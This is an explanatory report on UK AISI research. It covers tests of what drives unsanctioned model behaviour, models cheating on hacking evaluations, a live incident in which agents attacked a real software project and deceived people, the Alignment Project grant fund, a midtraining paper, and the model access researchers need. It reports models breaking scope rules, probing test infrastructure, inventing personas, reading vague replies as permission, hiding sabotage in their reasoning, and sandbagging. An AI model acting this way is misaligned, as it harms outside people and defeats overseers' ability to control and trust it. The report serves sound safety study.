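### Avoiding a circular result

The models hardly ever misbehaved in the first versions of the tests, so Järviniemi and colleagues had to rewrite the environments until some did. This can create false findings. Suppose researchers try 40 wordings of a scenario that includes a threat of shutdown, and keep the one that produces the most misbehaviour. Its high rate will be due in part to luck, and in part to how well the wording happens to fit the threat. When the researchers remove the threat, the rate will probably fall even if the model has no interest in its own survival.

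This is circular analysis, in which researchers choose their materials using the same result they later present as a discovery. Järviniemi and colleagues guarded against it by testing each rewrite on random combinations of the factors and keeping rewrites that raised the average rate. They also picked the AI models for these trials at random, so that the scenarios would not be tailored to one model. They registered their questions and main analyses in advance.

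These precautions make comparisons between factors more trustworthy, but the scenarios still aren't typical of ordinary work because the researchers chose them for producing misbehaviour.

### Which changes mattered

Goal instructions and goal conflicts had some of the largest effects. When either had a clear effect on a model in an environment, it increased unsanctioned behaviour 92% of the time. Telling a model not to act against people's wishes also had a large effect, as did telling it to act independently or to consult someone. Threats had less consistent effects, and oversight had even weaker effects.

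To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers measured how much each improved the statistical model's fit to the data. If A is the improvement from the strategic factors alone, B the improvement from the non-strategic ones alone and C the improvement from all 12, the strategic share is

(A − B + C) / 2C.

For example, with improvements of 60, 50 and 100, the share would be 55%. The strategic factors' share averaged slightly over half across the 17 AI models with enough data, and was between 30% and 70% in most of them. Järviniemi and colleagues were unsure whether half was high or low. The share was not clearly higher or lower in more capable models.

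The result for efficacy is more informative, because a scheming model's behaviour should depend on whether its plan will work. In one scenario, the user was due to meet the recipient of an email later that day, so withholding the email would achieve nothing. Changes like this made little difference. This is some evidence that the models weren't calculating the consequences of their misbehaviour, but they may have missed the clues, which were subtle, whereas the goal conflicts often ran to several paragraphs.

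More capable models tended to react more strongly to goal conflicts, especially the Claude 4.5 family. Much of this effect came from the task of sending an email about computer chips. These models almost always sent it when there was no conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user for clarification despite the deadline. Carelessness can't explain this difference, because it would have occurred in both cases, but the models may have been cautious rather than disloyal.

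A model's overall rate of misbehaviour is even harder to interpret. GPT-5's rate was 9%, but all 678 cases came from one environment, where it had to compile a review and flag an incorrect automated decision. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that confusion about the task may explain some of these cases. Some models also recognised that they were being tested, which further limits what can be inferred about real use.

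The 12 factors did not include task difficulty. This is a significant omission, because UK AISI has since found its most serious examples of unsanctioned behaviour in tests of hacking ability, often when a model was stuck.

### Cheating on tests of hacking ability

In these tests, a model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of text. It may hack, but only within a defined scope and set of rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as going outside the scope or breaking a rule to reach the goal by a shortcut. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

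The institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic in 475 runs each, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). All five tried to cheat, though nobody had prompted them to. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The difference, about 67 runs against 60, could easily be due to chance. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating and concluded that the details of a model's training matter a great deal.

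Some models searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked systems that were not the target or probed the testing software for the answer. In one case, staff had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but the institute thought it could have succeeded if the infrastructure had been less secure.

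UK AISI found these attempts by having a language model review every run. It checked this monitor against examples of cheating that people had identified, but the monitor can still miss cases, so the true rates may be higher. Asking the models was less useful, because they did not reliably admit to cheating and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. In some other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI also has a Control Red Team that tests the monitors frontier developers use internally.

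Cheating of this kind could make a model look more capable than it is, the opposite of sandbagging. It is also hard to attribute to a hidden goal, since the model is trying to complete the task it was given.

### When the targets were real

A week after the institute published these findings, its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the data came from an exercise in which seven models attempted hacking challenges on simulated networks. Staff had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests. In 10 of the 122 runs, the models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

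In the most serious case, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software that others rely on. It tried to get malicious code into a public software project, invented people to vouch for the code, and contacted real people to try to deceive them. One of the project's human maintainers refused the code, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert.

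Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run. The actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of 44 with the other five models. The difference between models is large, even though the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

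AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete their task. The challenge was hard, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt made it seem to have no legitimate solution. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt can't explain every case. According to the institute, nobody had specifically told the agents not to exploit their internet access or deceive people, because such instructions had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training.

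OpenAI described its model's part somewhat differently. It said both actions consisted of using the internet in ways the prompt prohibited, according to The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей*, which cites Reuters. If so, GPT-5.6 Sol broke an explicit rule rather than exploiting the lack of one. Anthropic thanked the institute and called for a broader discussion of how to test increasingly capable agents safely. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a Californian non-profit, concluded that Anthropic has less control over its models than it thinks.

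A more charitable explanation is that Mythos 5 thought everyone it met was part of the exercise. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* gives this some support, reporting that the agent's reasoning treated the code-sharing site GitHub as probably real but apparently treated the developers it was targeting as part of the test.

### Replaying the decision

UK AISI tested this explanation in a follow-up published on 23 October. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether going ahead with the attack would be harmful. In some versions, they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

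This is like the study of environmental factors, applied to a single decision. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it mistook a real person for a simulated one, correcting the mistake should have reduced the attacks, but it did not. When asked, the model agreed that the attack would do harm, and then carried it out. In its reasoning, it wrongly concluded that real targets were simulated, but never made the opposite mistake. The institute called this "motivated reasoning" because the errors consistently favoured continuing the task. Mythos 5 may not have believed the edited summary, but that would not explain why it acknowledged the harm.

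Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic ran its own replays from a particular point in the transcript, Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. All four faced the same task and the same earlier failures, so pressure to finish cannot be the whole explanation. Something about Mythos 5 made it much more likely to attack under that pressure, although the other models were at a slight disadvantage because they were continuing a transcript they had not produced.

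Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but that the underlying failures were worth studying because they might not be limited to hacking tests.

### A simulation based on the incident

In September, UK AISI tested whether OpenAI's models would do something similar, this time without internet access. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* explains that the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts at a task and could then attack simulated software projects outside the test's scope. The cyber classifiers were again off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%.

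The researchers then tried stricter instructions, which limited the model to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets that were not on the list. It sometimes justified this by claiming that the attack was harmless or that the rules did not forbid it.

Unlike the two older models, Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A well-behaved assistant should ask, so the 29.2% partly reflects how the researchers chose to answer. Replying with a clear "no" would help to distinguish a model that misreads vague permission from one that ignores a refusal.

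Astra may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, which was the institute's main reservation, according to Help Net Security. The institute thought the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation too, based on the transcripts and earlier incidents.

OpenAI's overall view is more favourable, as its own alignment evaluations indicated that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, one OpenAI simulation of 54,218 tasks produced 34 serious warnings about Astra, or about one per 1,600 tasks, and 73 about GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was more likely to look for passwords and other credentials.

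These results are compatible, since Astra may behave better than its predecessor on a broad range of tasks but worse when stuck on a difficult hacking problem. Which model looks safer depends on the situations tested, so neither the company nor the institute can determine which is safer from one overall rate.

### Task pressure or hidden goals

In the hacking tests, the unsanctioned actions generally helped the model do what it had been asked to do, so a hidden goal isn't needed to explain them. None of these tests provides clear evidence of one. If the cause is pressure to finish, developers could train models to give up on impossible tasks and report failure. This training might not fix a model with a hidden goal, because the model could learn to report failure during training and still pursue its goal elsewhere.

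But task pressure is not a reassuring explanation. Companies will inevitably give agents some tasks that turn out to be impossible, and an agent that sabotages someone's software does that person the same harm whatever the agent's motive.

The tests ran with the model's cyber classifiers turned off. Removing these filters lets more dangerous actions through, but it doesn't give the model a reason to exceed its instructions. The results are therefore a better guide to what the model would attempt than to how many attacks would succeed against a public product's defences. That limitation matters less for Mythos 5, because Anthropic offers it only by invitation and without the classifiers built into Fable 5, the related model that is generally available, according to iTnews.

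How researchers build a scenario is a better reason for caution. The September simulation recreated conditions in which another model had already misbehaved, so the 29.2% figure is not an estimate of how often Astra would misbehave in ordinary work. The live-internet runs provide more natural evidence because nobody designed them to provoke an attack on outsiders, but they include only a few incidents, and some of the prompts were faulty.

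A better test of task pressure would apply the method of the environmental factors study to hacking. Researchers could randomly vary whether a task is solvable, whether the rules forbid outside targets and whether a person refuses permission. If unsanctioned actions mostly disappeared when the task had a legitimate solution, task pressure would be the likely cause.

UK AISI is tightening network controls and adding monitoring that can stop an agent during a run, along with checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. It allowed no internet access in a later test, in which two Astra models broke into a simulated company network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error still gave the models more access at the start than the researchers had intended.

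## The Alignment Project and how its grants work

UK AISI's tests can show that a model misbehaves, but not how to fix it. The institute looks for fixes partly by paying outside researchers through the Alignment Project. The fund chose 60 projects in its first round, in fields as different as economics and cognitive science.

### Who pays

The fund opened on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). Ministers announced the first grants on 20 February 2026, at the end of an international AI summit in India. By then the fund had grown to over £27 million, for 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

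| Type of backer | At launch | Joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government bodies | UK AISI, the Canadian institute, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA | The Australian institute |
| Companies | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | OpenAI (£5.6 million), Microsoft |
| Philanthropies and research charities | CIFAR, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Renaissance Philanthropy |
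| Venture investors | Safe AI Fund | Sympatico Ventures |

ARIA is Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which backs high-risk projects, and CIFAR is the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. The February announcements gave a figure only for OpenAI's contribution. Its £5.6 million ($7.5 million) is about a fifth of the fund and nearly half of the money added after the launch. Some of the support is in computing resources, which Amazon Web Services and Anthropic were providing, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

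### From a short form to a monthly payment

Universities, non-profits and companies anywhere in the world could apply, even if they had not worked on alignment before. Applicants first submitted an expression of interest, which UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limited to 500 words on the problem and how to solve it, 500 on the timetable and 200 on the budget. The institute judged these forms on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver.

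UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 of the applications. Its timetable allowed one week for this, from the 10 September deadline to 17 September. If it kept to that schedule, it turned down about 700 proposals in five working days, though it could have started reading before the deadline.

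Each shortlisted applicant then had four weeks to write a full application. A research sponsor helped with the budget, the plan and the explanation of how the research would make AI safer. This help matters most to newcomers. For example, an economist might propose rewarding an AI system for good behaviour during audits, and a sponsor could point out that the system may detect when it is being audited.

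A separate panel assessed the full applications. UK AISI's *How to apply* specified that the panel would be independent of the sponsors, presumably because someone who has spent a month improving a proposal will want it to win. Of the 101 shortlisted applicants, 60 received grants, so most of the competition took place at the first stage. Overall, the figures are:

success rate = 60 / 800 = 7.5%

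average award = £27 million / 60 = £450,000

The true success rate is slightly lower, since there were more than 800 applications. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The average may overstate the cash researchers received if the £27 million includes computing credits.

UK AISI pays its grants monthly in arrears, after the researchers report on their milestones. A two-year project of average size receives about £18,750 a month. A university can pay salaries while it waits for the money, but a small non-profit may struggle, so the institute will consider one advance payment in exceptional circumstances. Paying in arrears lets the government stop funding a project that has stalled. It suits experiments better than mathematics, where a year of apparently fruitless work may come before a proof. When the project ends, the researchers submit a report, which the Alignment Project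 team checks against the agreed outcomes.

Researchers can also get credits for cloud computing and for using developers' models. According to the fund's home page, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the Alignment Team can provide an expert to discuss ideas with throughout the project. Private investors may put venture capital into start-ups that turn alignment research into products. UK AISI's *Grants* describes the institute's separate Challenge Fund, which offers grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for wider work on AI safety and security, including cyber-attacks and misuse.

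### What the fund wants to know

The fund supports research on how to prevent an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries to (control) and how to design a system that doesn't try to (alignment).

AISI grouped these questions by discipline so that specialists could go straight to their own field, and ordered the fields roughly from most theoretical to most experimental. The fields include computational complexity, game theory, cryptography and cognitive science. Some have much more detailed lists of problems than others. The level of detail reflects what the Alignment Team and its collaborators had worked on, and AISI warned applicants not to read it as a ranking of importance.

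Seven advisers guide the fund's direction. Two of them, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, particularly support its search for provable guarantees. Lincoln's reason, which UK AISI published, is that an alignment method has to withstand optimisation pressure. Training selects strongly for whatever earns a reward, so it may find a weakness that ordinary testing would miss. Marcelo Mattar, an adviser who studies psychology and neuroscience, argues that research on human intelligence can guide the development of aligned AI.

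### Four of the projects

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who work on mechanism design, the study of how to choose rules so that people pursuing their own interests produce the result the designer wants. For example, if the winner of a sealed auction pays the second-highest bid, nobody gains by bidding less than they think the item is worth. Bergemann, Morris and colleagues are looking for rules like this for AI systems and studying how a system's behaviour adapts to its user's preferences over time.

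One part of the project concerns memory, because developers can make an AI system forget things, which employers can't do with their staff. Suppose an AI agent has ten tasks and its owner will audit one of them at random. The agent gains 1 point each time it cheats unnoticed and loses 20 if the audit catches it. If it can't remember whether the audit has already happened, cheating on any one task is worth, on average,

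0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 points,

so it does better to be honest every time. But if it remembers that the audit came on the third task, it can safely cheat on the other seven.

This only works on an agent that weighs gains against losses, and it isn't clear that current models do. In the UK AISI study of environmental factors, the models behaved much the same whether or not an unsanctioned action would achieve anything. The economists' methods may therefore be more useful for later systems that weigh consequences more carefully.

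At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Many sets of weights may fit the training data equally well, and it is hard to predict which one an optimiser will reach. This is a safety problem if some produce an honest model and others a model that only seems honest in training. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca have developed an optimiser, Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The project will test it at a larger scale and see whether researchers can use it to steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions and towards more complex, aligned ones. Even if this succeeds, researchers will still have to work out which solutions are aligned.

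LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI that it hopes will be safe by design. Part of the system tracks where web text came from and how far to trust it. If a forum post claims that a supplement cures migraines, the system should learn that somebody made the claim, not that it is true. Another part proposes hypotheses, which a verifier then checks. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the verifier to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of hidden aims. The exchange will be much less useful if it leaves out what determines the answer, as models' written reasoning sometimes did in UK AISI's hacking tests.

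Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping are studying evaluation awareness at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany. Their grant pays for five full-time researchers for two years. UK AISI has an immediate use for this work, because recent models can often recognise its simulations.

### An early result

The fund announced its grants in February, so most of the projects have had little time to produce results. One paper that has appeared, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), examines a method meant to make models behave well in situations their training did not cover. The paper comes mainly from Arcadia Impact, an AI safety non-profit, and its acknowledgements list the Alignment Project and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

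Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text and later use examples and rewards to teach it how to behave. Because they can't give an example for every situation, some add a stage in between, called alignment midtraining. In this stage the model trains on many documents that describe the principles it should follow. They hope the model will learn the principles and apply them in situations the later examples don't cover.

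Baines and colleagues tested this in an invented world where a model has to choose one of five ships for a trading voyage. They gave one version documents about dispatchers who follow a charter with seven rules, and another version documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both versions on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice, so the examples did not reveal which motive was correct. Midtraining appeared to have worked. In test cases where the two motives conflicted, the first version followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

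The researchers then repeated the charter version's later training, but replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite having trained on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) about it. Yet in conversation, its answers still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

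In another experiment, the later examples demonstrated five of the charter's rules and left out the other two. This is closer to what developers hope midtraining can do, which is to make a model follow principles they have not been able to demonstrate. Midtraining raised how often the largest model followed the two missing rules from 19% to 53%, but a smaller model improved only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank further when the documents only described those two rules without demonstrating them.

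The researchers also tried reinforcement learning instead of examples. One model often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the profitable ship anyway. This suggests that midtraining can teach a model a principle without making the model act on it.

An invented shipping world differs a lot from a chatbot's work, and Baines and colleagues used a much shorter version of the training that turns a model into an assistant. They also don't know exactly how developers carry out midtraining. They conclude only that there isn't enough public evidence to be confident that the method solves the main difficulties of aligning powerful AI. A developer with better results could respond by publishing them.

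### Can outsiders solve these problems?

The fund's design assumes that specialists can make progress on an alignment problem once it is stated in the language of their field. The theory of debate provides some evidence for this. Researchers were able to repair the main theorem about prover-estimator debate because it was stated precisely enough for anyone with the right training to check.

But someone first has to choose the right statement to prove. Resolution, Irving's new organisation, suggested in its launch announcement that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. If the Alignment Team defines honesty badly, a mathematician could prove a good theorem about it that makes no AI system safer. Research sponsors are meant to prevent this, but they mostly see the problem the same way as the team that wrote the questions.

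Resolution's founders also include Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts from the Alignment Team, which ran the fund, and researchers from Timaeus, a non-profit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. They argue for putting many kinds of theorist in one organisation, partly because they think small non-profits have failed to change how developers train their largest models. Problems in one field may also need solutions from another. For example, game theorists might show that debate is safe when both players use their best strategies, but that result only helps if training leads the players to those strategies, which is a question for learning theorists. If separate groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they will have only about six exchanges before it arrives.

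This is a serious criticism of spreading money over 60 projects, especially as some of the critics had worked in the team that did so. They were also recruiting staff and raising funds for the alternative, so they had reason to emphasise its advantages. They do not reject outside work, since Resolution plans to collaborate with universities and smaller organisations. Frequent contact probably matters less for a well-defined conjecture than for a question nobody has yet stated properly.

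The midtraining paper is weak evidence either way, because most of the team already worked at an AI safety organisation. A better test will be whether a developer or UK AISI uses anything the economists and physicists produce.

### Money from the developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft help fund research into faults their own products may have. A company could use its position to favour proposals that make its methods look good. Researchers might also censor themselves, for instance by dropping a critical project because they hope for another grant or more free credits. This self-censorship is hard to detect because the panel never sees the proposal.

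OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's contribution did not influence the selection process and only let the fund support more projects that experts had already vetted. At the average award, the £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects. The dates support OpenAI's account, since it was not among the backers when the applications came in. OpenAI also said it wants research it does not direct because today's dominant methods may stop working as AI advances, and outside groups are more likely to have developed alternatives.

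This answer is less convincing for Anthropic, which supported the fund from the beginning. The application guidance allowed each funder to review and score proposals by its own criteria, though Anthropic may never have done so. The guidance required the panel to be independent of the research sponsors, but not of the funders. It also did not specify how much a funder's score would count.

Some of the advisers have ties to AI companies or grant recipients. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer noted at the launch, and Sydney Levine is a visiting research scientist at Google DeepMind. Bengio founded LawZero, which won a grant. The published process does not give advisers a vote on individual awards, and it would be hard to find seven experts without connections in such a small field. Even so, the selection would be easier to trust if the institute named the panel's members and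 recorded who stepped aside from which decisions.

The midtraining paper is some evidence of grantees' independence. The charter in its experiments resembles the written principles on which developers train their models, and its findings are unwelcome for anyone relying on that approach. But we can't tell from one critical paper what other researchers chose not to propose. UK AISI also published embarrassing findings about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models while both companies were backing the fund, although this is better evidence of the institute's independence than of its grantees'. Companies may influence alignment researchers more through access to their models than by providing a fifth of one fund's money.

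Others doubt that the companies take the effort seriously. DIGIT, a technology news site, called £27 million a rounding error compared with the money going into faster AI development. It noted that OpenAI was close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion. OpenAI's grant is less than a thousandth of 1% of that, so at the least it is inexpensive publicity. The grant is still worth a great deal to the dozen or so projects it could support.

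### How the fund compares

The Alignment Project was large by the standards of alignment research in 2025. It began with about $20 million and grew to about $36 million, which it will pay out over more than one year. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's biggest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in the previous year. The fund was much smaller than Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme ARIA announced in 2024.

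Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving and increased its spending. In July 2026 it made a grant to Resolution that its chief executive, Alexander Berger, called "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment*, 2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million of the $160 million is a base grant and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs. The base grant alone is about three times the size of the Alignment Project.

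The grant also came faster. Coefficient Giving confirmed it six weeks after the first conversation, while the Alignment Project announced its awards more than five months after its application deadline. A government running an open competition among 800 applicants has to do more checking than a philanthropy that already knows whom it wants to fund, but the competition also gives a chance to people philanthropists haven't heard of.

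### The second round

In February 2026, UK AISI and its parent department both promised a second round for that summer, and in March the institute was still telling applicants to expect one. By August, according to the fund's home page, applications were closed and UK AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants.

The home page did not give a reason. Irving, Pfau and Holness-Tofts had announced Resolution in the meantime, and more of the Alignment Team was to follow them. Their departure may have made another round difficult, because the first had required sponsors for 101 shortlisted applicants, as well as experts to support the winners. The institute may also have wanted to see some results before it gave out more money.

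Resolution intends to fund some outside alignment researchers, but describes its budget for this as small. The Alignment Project tried to attract people who had never thought about alignment, whereas Resolution wants experienced researchers and doesn't currently plan to train people who need substantial mentoring. Its founders acknowledged that this might reduce opportunities for people early in their careers, and asked for ideas on how the field could create more.

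The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026 that the government would give UK AISI an additional £120 million, more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. The report focused on cyber-attacks and biological threats and did not mention alignment grants.

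## Which kinds of model access alignment research needs

A grant can pay for a researcher's time and computing, but it doesn't give them access to a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a developer can give outsiders: access to the model, information about it, and time. Plenty of one may not make up for too little of another. For example, an evaluator with only a week can't make much use of a thousand pages of documentation.

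### Testing from outside

Many behavioural tests need only the public interface that any customer can use. A researcher can give the model a scenario, vary the details and count how often it misbehaves. This requires almost nothing from the developer and reveals few secrets. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least the ability to query the system, because this gives concrete evidence of how that particular system behaves.

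Customers can't be sure that the system stays the same. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that providers sometimes swap in a weaker or compressed model at busy times without telling anyone. Limits on requests also make rare behaviour hard to find. A researcher needs about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing something that a model does once in 10,000.

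A pre-release snapshot lets researchers find faults while the developer can still retrain the model or delay its release. But the developer has to reveal an unannounced product and support the testers while preparing to launch it. The model may also change before release, so the results may not fully apply to the public version. UK AISI has had snapshots of at least three Claude models: Opus 4.5, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. It had less than a week to evaluate Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. An EU code of practice suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

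Turning off the safeguards lets researchers see whether a model holds back by itself or a filter is stopping it. If an agent starts to attack a server and a filter blocks its next message, researchers can't tell whether the agent would have stopped anyway. Developers can switch off the filters or supply a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not had the usual training to refuse harmful requests. A helpful-only version is useful for measuring capability, but it is a poor guide to how the released model tends to behave because it lacks some of the training that shapes that behavior.

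OpenAI and Anthropic have both let UK AISI test models with their cyber filters off. A malicious evaluator could use such a model for a cyberattack. Honest evaluators can also cause trouble, as UK AISI found when agents running without cyber filters tried to deceive real people online. For work on safeguards, the two companies have also shared several versions of their filters, details of how the filters work and lists of known weaknesses. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes such in-depth access as necessary for that work. The work was about misuse, so it doesn't show that the institute's alignment researchers get the same help.

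### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary. A researcher who has the full text can compare what a model planned with what it told the user. UK AISI used this comparison to find that Mythos Preview often hid the sabotage it was continuing. The full text can also help explain a low score by showing whether the model lacked the ability, declined to help or failed on purpose. Developers have reason to be careful with this text, because rivals could train their own models on it.

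In its first sabotage tests, UK AISI could read the Claude models' reasoning but not GPT-5's. By September 2026 it was reporting what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had written in its reasoning, so the institute must have had access to at least some of it. Brundage and colleagues found that when developers share reasoning, they may provide only fixed examples instead of the text for every query. A researcher can't estimate how often something happens from examples the developer has chosen.

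### Changing the model and looking inside it

Fine-tuning (further training on a researcher's own examples) can reveal abilities that prompting does not. In UK AISI's auditing game, fine-tuning on one correct demonstration restored the abilities hidden by sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Fine-tuning can also bring back harmful abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed.

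Developers are wary of letting outsiders fine-tune their models freely because that comes close to letting them remove the safeguards. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which a few harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training. Finding the right fine-tuning settings can also take weeks or months, so outsiders work much faster with the developer's code and help. UK AISI's auditing game and its study of reward hacking both used open models, so neither shows whether a developer has let the institute fine-tune a closed one.

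A developer can also reveal part of what happens inside a language model without sharing the weights, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. If the model has to answer "approve" or "reject" and gives "approve" a probability of 0.0001, a researcher who can see the probabilities learns this from one query instead of tens of thousands. This saves fewer queries when the model reasons before answering, because the probability then depends on the reasoning it produced in that run.

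Even access to a model's output scores can reveal the width of its network, which developers may want to keep secret. If a model calculates scores for 100,000 possible words from 8,000 internal numbers, at most 8,000 sets of scores will be mathematically independent, however many a researcher collects. The researcher can work out the width by finding where this limit lies.

Researchers who have access to a model's weights and internal activity can use interpretability methods such as linear probes. They can also calculate gradients, which show how small changes inside the model or in its input would affect its output. For example, a model might misbehave only after a certain five-word phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ such phrases, far too many to try. Gradients can show which changes to a phrase are likely to bring the model closer to misbehaving. Researchers can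 also change the internal activity directly, and may provoke the behaviour without finding the phrase.

Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that a developer may want to limit even its own staff's access to the weights. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

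### Tracing a flaw and seeing the model at work

To find out where a flaw came from, a researcher needs to know how the model developed. Intermediate checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, can show when the flaw appeared. If there are 64 checkpoints and the flaw persists once it appears, the researcher can locate the change in six tests by testing the middle checkpoint and repeating this in whichever half contains the change. The researcher can then look at what the model was learning at that point. Confirming the cause usually means retraining the model without the suspect data, and only the developer can afford to do that for a large model.

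Checkpoints reveal less than training data, because a researcher can query an old version of a model without seeing its internals. The data would reveal how the company chooses, filters and generates its training material, and competitors could copy those methods. Privacy law may also restrict who can see some of the data.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that both institutes had access to its systems "at various stages of model development". That access may have included checkpoints, but Anthropic doesn't specify which versions the institutes received or whether their alignment researchers used them. According to Brundage and colleagues, as of January 2026 outside evaluators rarely if ever received training data or even basic documents about a model's training.

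Records of how a developer uses a model internally show what the model does in real work, with real permissions. A researcher could use them to check whether agents ignore instructions on actual safety projects, or whether the company's monitors detect it when they do. These records would contain source code, research plans and employees' messages, so the developer would have to spend time removing sensitive material or supervising the people who read it.

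Some outsiders have had partial access to developers' internal information. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, including information about the company's safeguards and its use of the models. UK AISI's published sabotage tests do not use developers' internal records, and it is not publicly known whether the institute has seen any for other purposes.

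### The least access each task needs

| Research task | Least access that makes it possible | What more access adds |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | The public interface, or a snapshot if the test is before release | With filters off, researchers can see what the model itself would do |
| Checking reasoning against output | The full reasoning text | Internal activity may reveal considerations the model doesn't write down |
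| Detecting sandbagging | The reasoning text if the model writes out its plan; otherwise fine-tuning | Probes may provide separate evidence of deception |
| Interpretability | Readings of internal activity | With weights and gradients, researchers can test what causes the behaviour |
| Tracing where a flaw came from | Checkpoints to find when it arose, and training data to find a likely cause | Retraining can confirm the cause |

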